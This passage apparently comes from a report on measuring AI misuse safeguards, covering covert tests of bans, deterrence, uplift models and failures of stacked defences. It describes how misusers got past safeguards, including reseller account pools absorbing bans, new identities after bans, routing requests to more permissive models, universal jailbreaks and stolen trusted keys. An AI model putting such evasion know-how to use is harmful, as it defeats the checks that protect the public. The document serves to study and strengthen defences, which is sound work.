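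For the most dangerous subjects, even a well-chosen proxy might produce a harmful answer. The developer could run its monitors on the answer but withhold it from the tester, much as GAO let the vendors ship the material and then refused delivery.

### What 20 probes can show

Suppose a developer runs 20 abusive-looking accounts and 20 matched benign ones for 30 days, with these illustrative results:

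| Stage reached | Abusive-looking accounts | Benign accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed sign-up | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 16 | 9 |
| Opened by a reviewer | 10 | 6 |
| Banned | 9 | 1 |

A test of the monitor alone would have shown that it catches 80% of abusive accounts, but the developer banned 45% of them (95% confidence interval 23% to 68%). The most common reason an abusive account escaped a ban was that nobody opened its flag, which happened six times. If reviewers had opened all 16 flags and been right as often as before, they would have banned about 14 accounts. With a perfect monitor and the same backlog, they would have banned only about 11.

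The benign accounts show how well the system distinguishes purpose from subject matter. The monitor flagged nearly half of them, and the reviewers corrected most of these mistakes. Because the mix of accounts was unrealistic, these figures can't show precision on the whole service.

Results are easiest to misread when the developer catches all of the probes or none of them. If it catches none of 20, its true detection rate could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate the chance of missing all 20 is 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5%. By the same reasoning, a developer that catches all 20 can claim with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least about 86%. To claim at least 95% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

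These limits apply only to the kinds of misuse tested, as with the seeded cases used earlier to estimate recall. Suppose the developer catches all ten probes that ask for phishing emails but none of the ten that split a task across accounts. The combined catch rate is 50%, which doesn't describe either kind of probe. The developer can claim to catch at least 74% of probes like the phishing ones, and it may catch up to 26% of probes like those that split a task.

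The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent. If four testers run five accounts each, and catching one account leads the developer to the tester's other four, then 20 bans amount to four separate detections. Four out of four gives a lower limit of only 47%. The evaluator should therefore report the number of testers, devices and payment methods as well as the number of accounts.

### Side effects of a covert test

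Reviewers spend time on test accounts instead of real ones. At 15 minutes each, the 16 accounts they opened in the example would take four hours. If 0.9% of ordinary flags are abusive, as in the earlier example, postponing 16 of those reviews has about a one in seven chance of delaying the discovery of an abuser. That risk seems worth taking to learn that the team leaves more than a third of its flags unread. A convincing test account could take up much more time if it set off a full investigation.

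Staff who respond well to a covert test can also end up involving the police. During GAO's 2022 investigation, one foreign vendor checked the forged licence with a state regulator, even though US rules didn't require the check and the vendor risked losing a sale. The regulator called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO abandoned the purchase. The ECB tells control teams to pause a test if somebody files a police report. For an AI service, the informed group should stop any referral from leaving the company and record that the staff decided to make it. Test identities shouldn't include the details of real people who haven't agreed to take part, because a report that reaches the police could put an innocent person under suspicion.

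Test accounts can contaminate the developer's own data too. Suppose staff find ten real cases of a rare kind of misuse, along with ten test accounts. If engineers train the next classifier on all 20, it may learn to recognise the testers' habits instead of the abusers'. The informed group should remove the test accounts from training data, ban totals and any information the developer shares with other companies. After GAO's 2016 test, the NRC had to do a similar clean-up, making sure that the state revoked the licence and told manufacturers and distributors.

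Staff may also realise they are being tested, especially in a trusted-access programme with a few dozen members. Global Shell Games left at least three months between approaches to the same firm to reduce this risk. The ECB prefers external testers, partly because a firm's own staff know what its defences can detect.

An evaluator can check whether the test stayed secret. Before revealing which accounts were tests, the informed group gives reviewers a mixed list of 20 test accounts and 20 real ones and asks which they had suspected of being tests. If the reviewers pick 12 of the test accounts and 2 of the real ones, the measured detection rate is unreliable.

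Staff can know that covert tests happen occasionally, as long as they don't know when. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a plan by a biotechnology research consortium, involved gene-synthesis providers and law enforcement in designing the tests. General notice makes a test fairer, but it may also make staff more careful, in which case the result would apply only while they expect further tests.

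### Who can give permission

The ECB considers that a contract and the tested firm's full consent remove many of the legal concerns, though it still requires legal analysis and forbids illegal acts. An AI developer can waive its own terms of service, but it can't consent for its ID-checking company, a payment provider or a cloud reseller. TIBER-EU lets outside suppliers join the control team, which would also work here. A developer also can't authorise anyone to forge a passport, so a private team can't simply copy GAO's use of a forged licence.

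Outside researchers who test without the developer's consent are in a much weaker position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that even trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith research) may not clearly protect them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

A covert test of bans also involves using false names, opening several accounts and returning after a ban. A safe harbour for jailbreak research wouldn't necessarily cover any of these. To cover them, it would have to list the permitted acts, limit the number of accounts, require harmless proxies and provide a contact in case the police became involved.

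Researchers would also have to register, but registering with the developer could reveal the test. An independent body, such as a government AI institute, could hold the registrations under an agreement the developer signed in advance. The developer's staff would then know that outsiders might test them, but not who or when.

A developer that expected to do badly could refuse to sign. Some European financial firms can't refuse, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to undergo this kind of testing.

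## Measuring whether enforcement deters misuse

A covert test can measure how often a developer catches misusers, but not how would-be misusers respond to the threat of a ban. Some may never attempt misuse, some may give up after a ban, and others may come back or go elsewhere. The developer mostly sees how many abusive accounts it detects, and that number can fall for several of these reasons.

### What a fall in detected misuse can hide

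Suppose a developer finds 1,000 abusive accounts in January and 600 in June. The missing 400 could reflect any mixture of these outcomes:

| What the misusers did | Effect on the developer's count | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | Lowers it | Comparison with similar people who faced weaker enforcement |
| Stopped after a ban | Lowers it | Follow-up after the ban, including on other services |
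| Returned under new accounts | Raises it, unless the new accounts escape detection | Links between new accounts and banned ones |
| Moved to another service or an open-weight model | Lowers it | Data from other companies or from victims |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't ban anyone from using it. People who switch to one may continue the same misuse, but the charts of the developer they left will look the same as if they had stopped.

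Criminologists have names for some of these effects. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on punishment and crime, Nagin describes general deterrence, where the threat of punishment discourages people, and specific deterrence, where the experience of it does. Prison also prevents crime by incapacitation, because offenders can't burgle houses while they are locked up. A ban incapacitates less than prison does, because it disables only an account and the owner can open another.

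An evaluator shouldn't assume that a ban makes the banned user less likely to misuse AI again. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that imprisonment, compared with punishments outside prison, has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence theory distinguishes how likely a punishment is (certainty), how soon it follows the offence (speed) and how unpleasant it is (severity). Nagin finds much stronger evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. He adds that the certainty of being caught matters more than the certainty of being punished afterwards.

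For example, he cites a study that found no apparent deterrent effect from Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened people with much longer sentences for gun crimes. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence than among a similar group who didn't.

A ban could be fairly certain, but only if both monitoring and review work. In the illustrative covert test, a misuser would care about the 45% of accounts that the developer banned, rather than the 80% that its monitor flagged.

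Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks speed second, ahead of severity, while Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, because people may want to get an unpleasant punishment over with. On an AI service, speed also matters because a ban that arrives after the user has finished the task takes away very little.

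Low severity is probably the main weakness of most bans as deterrents. Nagin suggests that arrest deters people partly because they fear censure from friends and family and the loss of their social standing. Someone who loses an account opened with a throwaway email address risks neither. A company that depends on an API has much more to lose, and so does someone who has verified an account under their own name and can't verify another.

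The punishment doesn't have to be harsh, however. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. The threat worked because jail was both likely and unpleasant. If replacing an account takes five minutes, a ban may not be unpleasant enough to deter misuse, even if it is certain.

People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, reports that police crackdowns usually deter crime at first, but that the effect tends to fade even while the crackdown continues. One explanation is that people learn they had overestimated their chance of getting caught. An evaluator who measures misuse only in the month after a new policy could easily mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one.

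### Designs for measuring deterrence

If a developer plans to introduce identity checks anyway, it can introduce them in some countries before others, preferably in random order. Countries still waiting for the checks serve as a control group. The main danger is that misusers move between the groups. Suppose two countries each have 100 misusers, and 30 of those in the country with checks sign up through the other country instead. The counts become 70 and 130. An evaluator who only compared the two countries would conclude that the checks cut misuse by 46%, although the total is still 200. The evaluator should therefore track the total as well as the difference, and look for users who hide their location when they sign up.

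When a change applies to everyone at once, an interrupted time series can help measure its effect. The evaluator fits a model of the trend and any seasonal pattern to months or years of earlier data, then tests whether misuse after the change departs from the model's predictions. Nagin's 1998 review notes that the best such studies also have a control group, which helps rule out simultaneous events as the cause.

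Warnings are easier to randomise than bans. A developer could take accounts with a first, low-risk violation and randomly warn half of them. If 30% of unwarned users break the rules again, the developer would need about 860 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 24% among warned users. It would be wrong to leave a suspected bomb-maker unwarned for the sake of an experiment, so the result would apply only to milder misuse.

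Warned users may also learn to hide their misuse, and reviewers who count only later flags will mistake this for deterrence. Reviewers should instead read a random sample of later conversations from both groups, without knowing who received a warning, and look for new accounts linked to either group.

Linking accounts is also the best way to measure what happens after a ban. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) distinguishes ban evasion, where someone opens a new account after losing the old one, from sockpuppetry, where someone runs several accounts at once. Its three tasks are predicting who will evade a ban, detecting a new account soon after it is created, and matching it to the old one when the new account is itself banned. A developer that can do only the third will learn how many people returned, but too late to stop them.

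Suppose a developer bans 100 people and, over the next 90 days, links 20 of them to new accounts. The return rate is at least 20%. To estimate how many returns it missed, the developer can stage bans on testers and have them come back. If it recognises half of the returning testers, the true rate is probably nearer 40%, assuming that misusers are no better at hiding than testers. The other 60 people may have stopped or gone to a competitor. Companies could find some of those who switched by comparing privacy-protected identifiers of banned users.

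Outsiders can use black-market account prices as a rough check on whether enforcement deters misuse. If enforcement gets tougher, working accounts should cost more or last for less time. For example, if a hypothetical $20 account lasts 20 days, access costs $1 a day. If the price rises to $30 and accounts last only five days, access costs $6 a day, six times as much, even though the price per account has risen by only half. But a popular new model would also raise prices by increasing demand. Tracking account prices at a similar service would help separate the effects of enforcement and demand.

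### A comparison that goes wrong

Here is an illustrative case in which a developer introduces identity checks in one group of countries and leaves a similar group unchanged:

| | Abusive accounts detected in the six months before | In the six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with new checks | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| Countries without them | 200 | 180 | −10% |

The developer found 120 abusive accounts in the first group, 33% fewer than the 180 it would have expected without the checks. The expected number accounts for the 10% fall in detected misuse where nothing changed, which is why the developer shouldn't claim a 40% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the 33% reduction runs from about 10% to 51%, and would be wider if many of the accounts belonged to the same few networks.

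This calculation assumes that the detector worked equally well throughout. Suppose it had caught half of all abusive accounts before the checks, so each group really had 400. Afterwards, the developer decided that verified users were less risky and set a higher threshold for flagging them. These are three possible situations in the countries with checks:

| What changed | Abusive accounts afterwards | Recall afterwards | Accounts detected |
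|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse fell and detection stayed the same | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| Misuse followed the control group and detection got worse | 360 | 33% | 120 |
| Misuse fell and detection improved | 240 | 75% | 180 |

In the middle row, the checks deterred nobody, but the developer's figures are the same as if the checks had cut misuse by a third. In the bottom row, the checks worked, but a better detector hid the drop in misuse. The control group can't correct for either error, because the detector changed only in the countries with checks.

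To solve this, the evaluator should keep an unchanged copy of the old detector running on both groups, with the same threshold, and compare only its results. Because misusers may adapt to the old detector, the evaluator should also plant test accounts in both groups before and after the change. If recall on test accounts fell from 50% to 33% only in the countries with checks, correcting for that drop would remove the apparent deterrent effect.

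### Police action against denial-of-service sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as "booters" sell these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. Researchers can count many of the attacks from outside, whichever site sold them, so they can see some of the displacement when enforcement against one site sends customers to another. A single AI developer would miss similar displacement to other developers' models.

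On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using an interrupted time series and four sets of attack data. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, with no clear effect.

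Over half of the booters seized in December came back, typically within a day, as did all 11 seized in May. The replacement sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, but attack numbers recovered, mostly through new, smaller booters. If the police had counted only visits to the seized booters and their replacements, they would have greatly overestimated the effect. AI developers make the same mistake when they judge a ban by what happens on their own service.

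Attacks often fall at Christmas, which makes the result less certain. In one dataset, gathered from decoy computers, the estimated fall after the December 2022 seizures was 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 62%. The estimated fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, was 37%. All four datasets showed a significant fall in 2022 but only two did in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

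Earlier police actions varied widely in effectiveness. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, evaluated several of them. A summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation reports that arrests reduced attacks for about two weeks and that sentencing had no widespread effect. Taking down infrastructure had a much larger effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the seizure of 15 booters in December 2018 and found that the reduction was again temporary. One seized booter had a replacement domain among the world's million most popular sites within three days, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

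Warnings produced the most encouraging result. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

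The other countries served as a control group, which makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But booter use is very different from AI misuse. Many booter users are teenagers who don't realise they are breaking the law until they see a warning, whereas a criminal extorting companies already knows that it's illegal.

Short-lived effects may still be worthwhile if they deter casual users. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals. An AI developer could hope for a similar result from bans, but should then report results for casual and determined misusers separately, because a large overall fall might include hardly any of the people who worry the developer most.

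### Account networks that absorb bans

Some of the most detailed evidence on ban evasion at an AI company concerns distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from secretly using Claude for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

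The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that each ran large numbers of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

This arrangement weakens deterrence, because the reseller loses the account while the customer who broke the rules may barely notice. It also spreads the cost of each ban over many exchanges. If a replacement account cost $10 (an illustrative price) and the companies had to replace all 24,000, the bans would have added 1.5 cents to the cost of each exchange. At $100 per account, they would have added 15 cents, which might deter a student but probably not a company training a model.

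In September, Anthropic reported much larger totals:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

If Anthropic's attributions are right, neither bans nor public accusations stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot. The totals don't show how fast distillation grew, though, because the February figures have no dates and Anthropic has since improved its detection. Beijing has rejected similar accusations made in a US intelligence advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from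 copying its models.

Banning many accounts together didn't stop Alibaba either. It had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, or how much traffic was lost. Daily traffic totals for both pools would show whether the ban disrupted Alibaba's use for an hour or a week.

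Anthropic now tries to trace reseller accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts. It can also require identity verification for suspicious accounts, and bans those that fail. It could measure the effect of these checks by introducing them for a random half of the suspicious accounts and comparing how much distillation traffic remains from each organisation. Comparing individual accounts would be misleading, since a reseller could move its work from checked accounts to unchecked ones.

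Anthropic says that stronger safeguards led Zhipu, another Chinese developer, to give up trying to extract hacking capabilities from Fable. Zhipu switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees considered their safeguards weaker. This displacement was not necessarily a failure, since Zhipu may have learned less from the less capable Claude model. Anthropic's success in protecting Fable would also have contributed to a rise in the other company's misuse figures.

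Anthropic also reports that after it banned the platform for virologists mentioned earlier, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through subscriptions registered to new identities. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic's classifiers would therefore have blocked fewer of the platform's requests, even if the virologists were asking the same questions.

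These cases are poor evidence about ordinary misusers. Companies training models need millions of answers and can afford thousands of accounts. Those in China also have no legitimate alternative, because Anthropic doesn't sell access there. Published cases also overrepresent failures of enforcement, because a company can notice when a banned user returns but can seldom tell that one has given up.

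Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of how many people its bans or identity checks deter. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises the study of 832 banned accounts described earlier, but doesn't follow the users after their bans. Outsiders would learn more about deterrence from following even a random 100 of those users for a year than from another count of bans.

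### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers decided that the account broke the rules but showed no credible and imminent planning that would justify telling the police.

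About a dozen employees debated whether to contact the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since changed its criteria and that it would refer the same account today.

OpenAI also had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found the attacker's second account only after the police had released the attacker's name. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes this as evading the ban. O'Leary's letter omits when the attacker opened the second account and what they used it for. If the account already existed in June, OpenAI missed a parallel account rather than a returning user, and would need a different fix.

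Either way, OpenAI could find the account once it had a name, so an evaluator should ask which information linked the account to the name and why the automated system hadn't used it. Evaluators can also use such cases to estimate the system's recall. Suppose a developer learns the names of banned users from police inquiries or news reports, and searches for those names find second accounts for ten of them. If the automated system had already found four of those accounts, its estimated recall is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%.

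The case can't show how often bans work, because people who abandon a plan for violence after losing an account don't appear in the news. It does show that a developer can't treat a ban as evidence that the danger has passed. A ban may also stop the developer from seeing what the person does next, which is one reason to consider closer monitoring or a police referral in the most serious cases. Nobody knows whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack.

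### Whether open-weight models make deterrence futile

Some people consider enforcement pointless because a banned user can switch to an open-weight model. The Next Web describes a surveillance system that a consultant in Mali built with Claude, apparently for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect it.

The usual reply is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones and take effort to use, because someone has to find suitable hardware or a host, set up the model and get it to do the work. Harm could therefore fall even if every misuser switched. As an illustration, if 100 people each attempted an attack with a 20% chance of success using the best closed model but 8% using the best open one, moving them all to the open model would cut the expected number of successful attacks from 20 to 8. If the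 extra effort made 30 of them give up, it would fall to 5.6. The benefit would disappear if the open model caught up and became just as easy to use.

The distillation campaigns give some indirect support to the reply. Chinese companies that had their own models still went to a lot of trouble to use Claude, which suggests that they found it better for at least some purposes. A researcher working on bird flu also used Anthropic's weaker models, which had lighter biological safeguards, and Anthropic estimates that these gave much less help than its stronger models would have. But Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, and those models weren't open-weight.

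The Mali case is less reassuring because the consultant needed a strong model to write the software but not to run it, and the ban came after Claude had written it. Distillation could also shorten the lag. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that releasing those models openly would spread the capabilities further. If so, failing to deter a few companies from distilling Claude could make it harder to deter everyone else from misuse.

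How much displacement matters depends on the task. Open-weight models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, so a ban for phishing probably protects few victims unless the scammer gives up. For an attack that only the newest models can carry out, a ban may delay the attack until an open model can do the same. An evaluator can estimate that delay by giving testers the same harmless proxy tasks on the closed model and on the best open one, counting the hours they spend on setup. Evaluators should repeat the test whenever a much stronger open model appears, because the answer could change within a day.

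## Combining the results into one estimate of risk

The tests described so far give results in hours, dollars, percentages and days, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether all of its safeguards together are good enough. Clymer and colleagues make this judgment with an "uplift model", which estimates how much more harm people would do with the safeguarded AI assistant than without the assistant.

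### The uplift model

The model starts from the number of people who attempt a particular kind of large-scale harm each year and the damage each success would cause. It also requires estimates of how long people are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer, so more people give up before they succeed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
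|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Expected damage per success | Expert judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | Probability density of the time *t* that a person invests in total | Expert judgement |
| *n*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| *u*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
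| *Q* | Harmful requests per day that a person makes of the unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | Red-teaming, plus the time added per ban |
| *g*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the guarded assistant | Calculated from *u*, *Q* and *E* |

The integrals cover every possible time from zero upwards:

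risk without the assistant = *aD* ∫ *n*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

risk with the guarded assistant = *aD* ∫ *g*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk without the assistant

One more equation connects the guarded assistant to the unguarded one:

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose someone sends the unguarded assistant three requests a day and has a 2% chance of success after 60 requests, which takes 20 days. If getting those 60 answers from the guarded assistant takes another 30 days because they have to evade the safeguards, they reach the same 2% chance after 50 days.

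The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the unguarded curve, *u*(*t*), where it should use *n*(*t*). This is almost certainly a slip, because the paper defines a separate curve for the case with no assistant. Anyone who copied the printed formula would wrongly conclude that every guarded assistant has an uplift of zero or less, because safeguards only add time and so *g*(*t*) is never higher than *u*(*t*).

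### A worked case with expensive and cheap accounts

In a simplified example, a project needs 30 days of work with an unguarded assistant, and anyone who stops earlier fails. The time people are willing to persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share who last at least *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). Without safeguards, 61% would last the 30 days.

Suppose that a misuser spends five days on jailbreaking and loses ten accounts while evading the safeguards. If each account takes four days to replace, evasion adds 45 days, and 29% of misusers persist for long enough. If cheap accounts cut the replacement time to one day each, evasion adds 15 days, and 47% persist for long enough.

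To turn these shares into a risk, suppose also that ten people start each year, 1% of those who finish succeed, each success kills 1,000 people, and the project takes 100 days with no assistant:

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 19% | 19 | |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 61% | 61 | 42 |
| Guarded, expensive accounts | 75 | 29% | 29 | 10 |
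| Guarded, cheap accounts | 45 | 47% | 47 | 28 |

The safeguards remove about three-quarters of the added risk when accounts are expensive and about a third when they are cheap. If the developer had set a limit of 20 added deaths a year, evasion would have to take at least 27 days, so replacing an account would have to take about 2.2 days.

Averaging the testers' times before doing this calculation makes the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose evasion takes half of the testers 5 days and the other half 85. The average is still 45 days, but 56% of misusers would persist if they needed 5 days and 15% if they needed 85. Overall, 35% would persist, compared with the 29% that the average time implies. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by using the whole distribution of times.

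### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with misuse attempts that start at random times. On a chosen day, they introduce a universal jailbreak that makes the guarded assistant as helpful as an unguarded one. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster. The researchers run the simulation many times to estimate how quickly the risk rises.

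With the paper's example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because each attempt takes so long. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of recognising the problem, if necessary by restricting access. That leaves about two months to discover the problem, but one of the ten illustrative jailbreaks discussed earlier went unnoticed for 209 days. The measured response times described earlier can show whether the one-month promise is realistic.

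The three-month result doesn't carry over to other cases. In the worked case with expensive accounts, if the delays are evenly spread, someone 60 days into the 75-day project has done work that would take 24 days without safeguards. Once the jailbreak appears, they need only six more days instead of 15. Nobody who starts after the jailbreak can finish within 30 days, but so many people are already partway through that about 3.7 times as many finish in that period as would have without it. The annual rate of deaths would pass the developer's limit on the first day. The all-or-nothing 30-day requirement exaggerates this jump, but a developer still has to run the simulation with its own parameters.

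A one-month correction period is too long to prevent harms that take only days to carry out. If a hacking project took two days with an unguarded assistant, anyone who started in the first 28 days of a 30-day period could finish before it ended.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although a jailbreak that makes the news could attract more. It assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as an unguarded one, which probably overstates the risk. In Anthropic's public challenge for an early version of its classifiers, jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than unguarded ones on seven of the eight questions. This evidence is rough because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

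The published pseudo-code appears to contain an error too. After the jailbreak, it counts a person's earlier progress twice, by adding it to a new chance of success that already includes it. If someone's chance rose from 4% to 6%, the code would record it as 10%. If the paper's example has the same error, the real lag would be longer than three months.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the pass rates for each layer gives an estimate of the share of misusers who get past all of them, but this assumes the layers are independent. For example, if 10% of misusers get past identity verification, 10% get past the classifiers and 20% avoid a ban, the estimate is 0.2%.

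One stolen verified account could defeat all of these safeguards. Its owner has already passed the identity check. If the owner belongs to a trusted-access programme, the classifiers may be less strict. A long, ordinary account history may also make monitoring less likely to flag misuse. If 5% of misusers can get such an account and half of those then succeed, about 2.7% of all misusers get through, 13 times the original estimate.

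Differences in skill have a similar effect. Suppose one misuser in ten is a professional who gets past each layer 60% of the time, while everyone else does so 5% of the time. Each layer then lets through about 10% of misusers on average, and multiplying the three averages gives an estimate of about 0.1% for all three layers combined. The true figure is 2.2%, and nearly all of those who get through are professionals.

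In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that affected several layers at once. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer could have noticed. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that a dangerous person could probably have been hired by one.

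Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Most came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring only to the extent that the search could detect such misuse. Testing the classifiers and monitors separately couldn't have revealed the problem, because both may have worked perfectly wherever they were running.

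Clymer and colleagues add up delays, which avoids multiplying pass rates but still assumes that misusers face every delay. In the worked case, suppose a misuser can steal a trusted member's key in 10 days and then faces no other obstacle. The project would take 40 days, and 51% of people who could steal a key this way would persist, no matter how long it takes to replace ordinary accounts.

The evaluator should list the routes to the model, including stolen keys, lent accounts, resellers and contractor platforms, and estimate the risk from each separately. Within each route, the evaluator should estimate how well each layer stops people who have already got past the earlier ones. Covert live tests can measure this.

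### Where the measurements enter, and what the model assumes

Most of the earlier measurements have a place in the model or the simulation:

| Measurement | What it informs |
|---|---|
| Hours of jailbreaking and number of would-be bans | *E*(*r*) |
| Time and cost of a usable verified account | The time added per ban, and so *E*(*r*) |
| Share of abusive accounts banned in a covert test, and how soon | The number of bans to count in *E*(*r*) |
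| Time needed to get around a patch | *E*(*r*) |
| Discovery lag and time to patch | The correction period in the simulation |
| Experiments on deterrence | *a* and *f*(*t*) |

The table omits precision and wrongful bans because the model doesn't include harm to innocent users. The developer has to report both separately.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false but say all of them can be made conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. That takes more work for some assumptions than for others.

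The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If safeguards deter some people, this overstates the risk. But a capable assistant may encourage people who would never have tried alone. If it raised the number of attempts in the worked case from 10 to 15 a year, the guarded assistant would add 24 deaths a year instead of 10.

The model also assumes that misusers send the guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. A misuser might instead do the easy parts with an open-weight model and use the guarded assistant only for the few questions that nothing else can answer. They would spend less time on evasion than the testers did. A developer could check this by also timing testers on only the requests that experts consider hardest to answer elsewhere.

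In the model, the assistant affects risk only through time. The damage per success is fixed, so the model leaves out the possibility that an assistant helps someone build a deadlier weapon.

The hardest input to measure is probably *u*(*t*). Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Every participant made critical errors. The trial shows that the model helped, but a score for a two-day plan can't be converted into a chance of success after months of laboratory work.

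The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift against conventional tools, and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report compares its models with what attackers had in 2023. But a developer could include other companies' current models in the baseline. If a rival's model let people finish the worked project in 60 days, the guarded assistant, which takes 75 days with expensive accounts, would add no risk against that baseline. Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale has the same problem, and a fixed baseline such as 2023 avoids it.

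### Arguing without a number

In 2025 Anthropic declined to estimate the overall risk of AI-assisted weapons, because that risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It aimed instead to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in each. Its report examines seven ways a misuser might get help, including a private jailbreak, a trusted customer's stolen API key and theft of the model itself, and explains why Anthropic considers most of them unlikely.

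This argument covers routes that a single uplift calculation can easily leave out, but nobody can say how much its conclusion should change when the evidence does. The February 2026 report gave mixed evidence on Anthropic's forecast that publicly known universal jailbreaks would rarely be available. The company knew of no public ones since May 2025, but the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. It had also given less priority to offline monitoring, one of the six layers in its 2025 plan, because the results weren't "actionable enough". It still rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

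In August, after discovering the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that these levels have no strict definition. With a quantitative model, Anthropic would have had to state how much risk the slower fixes and weaker monitoring added.

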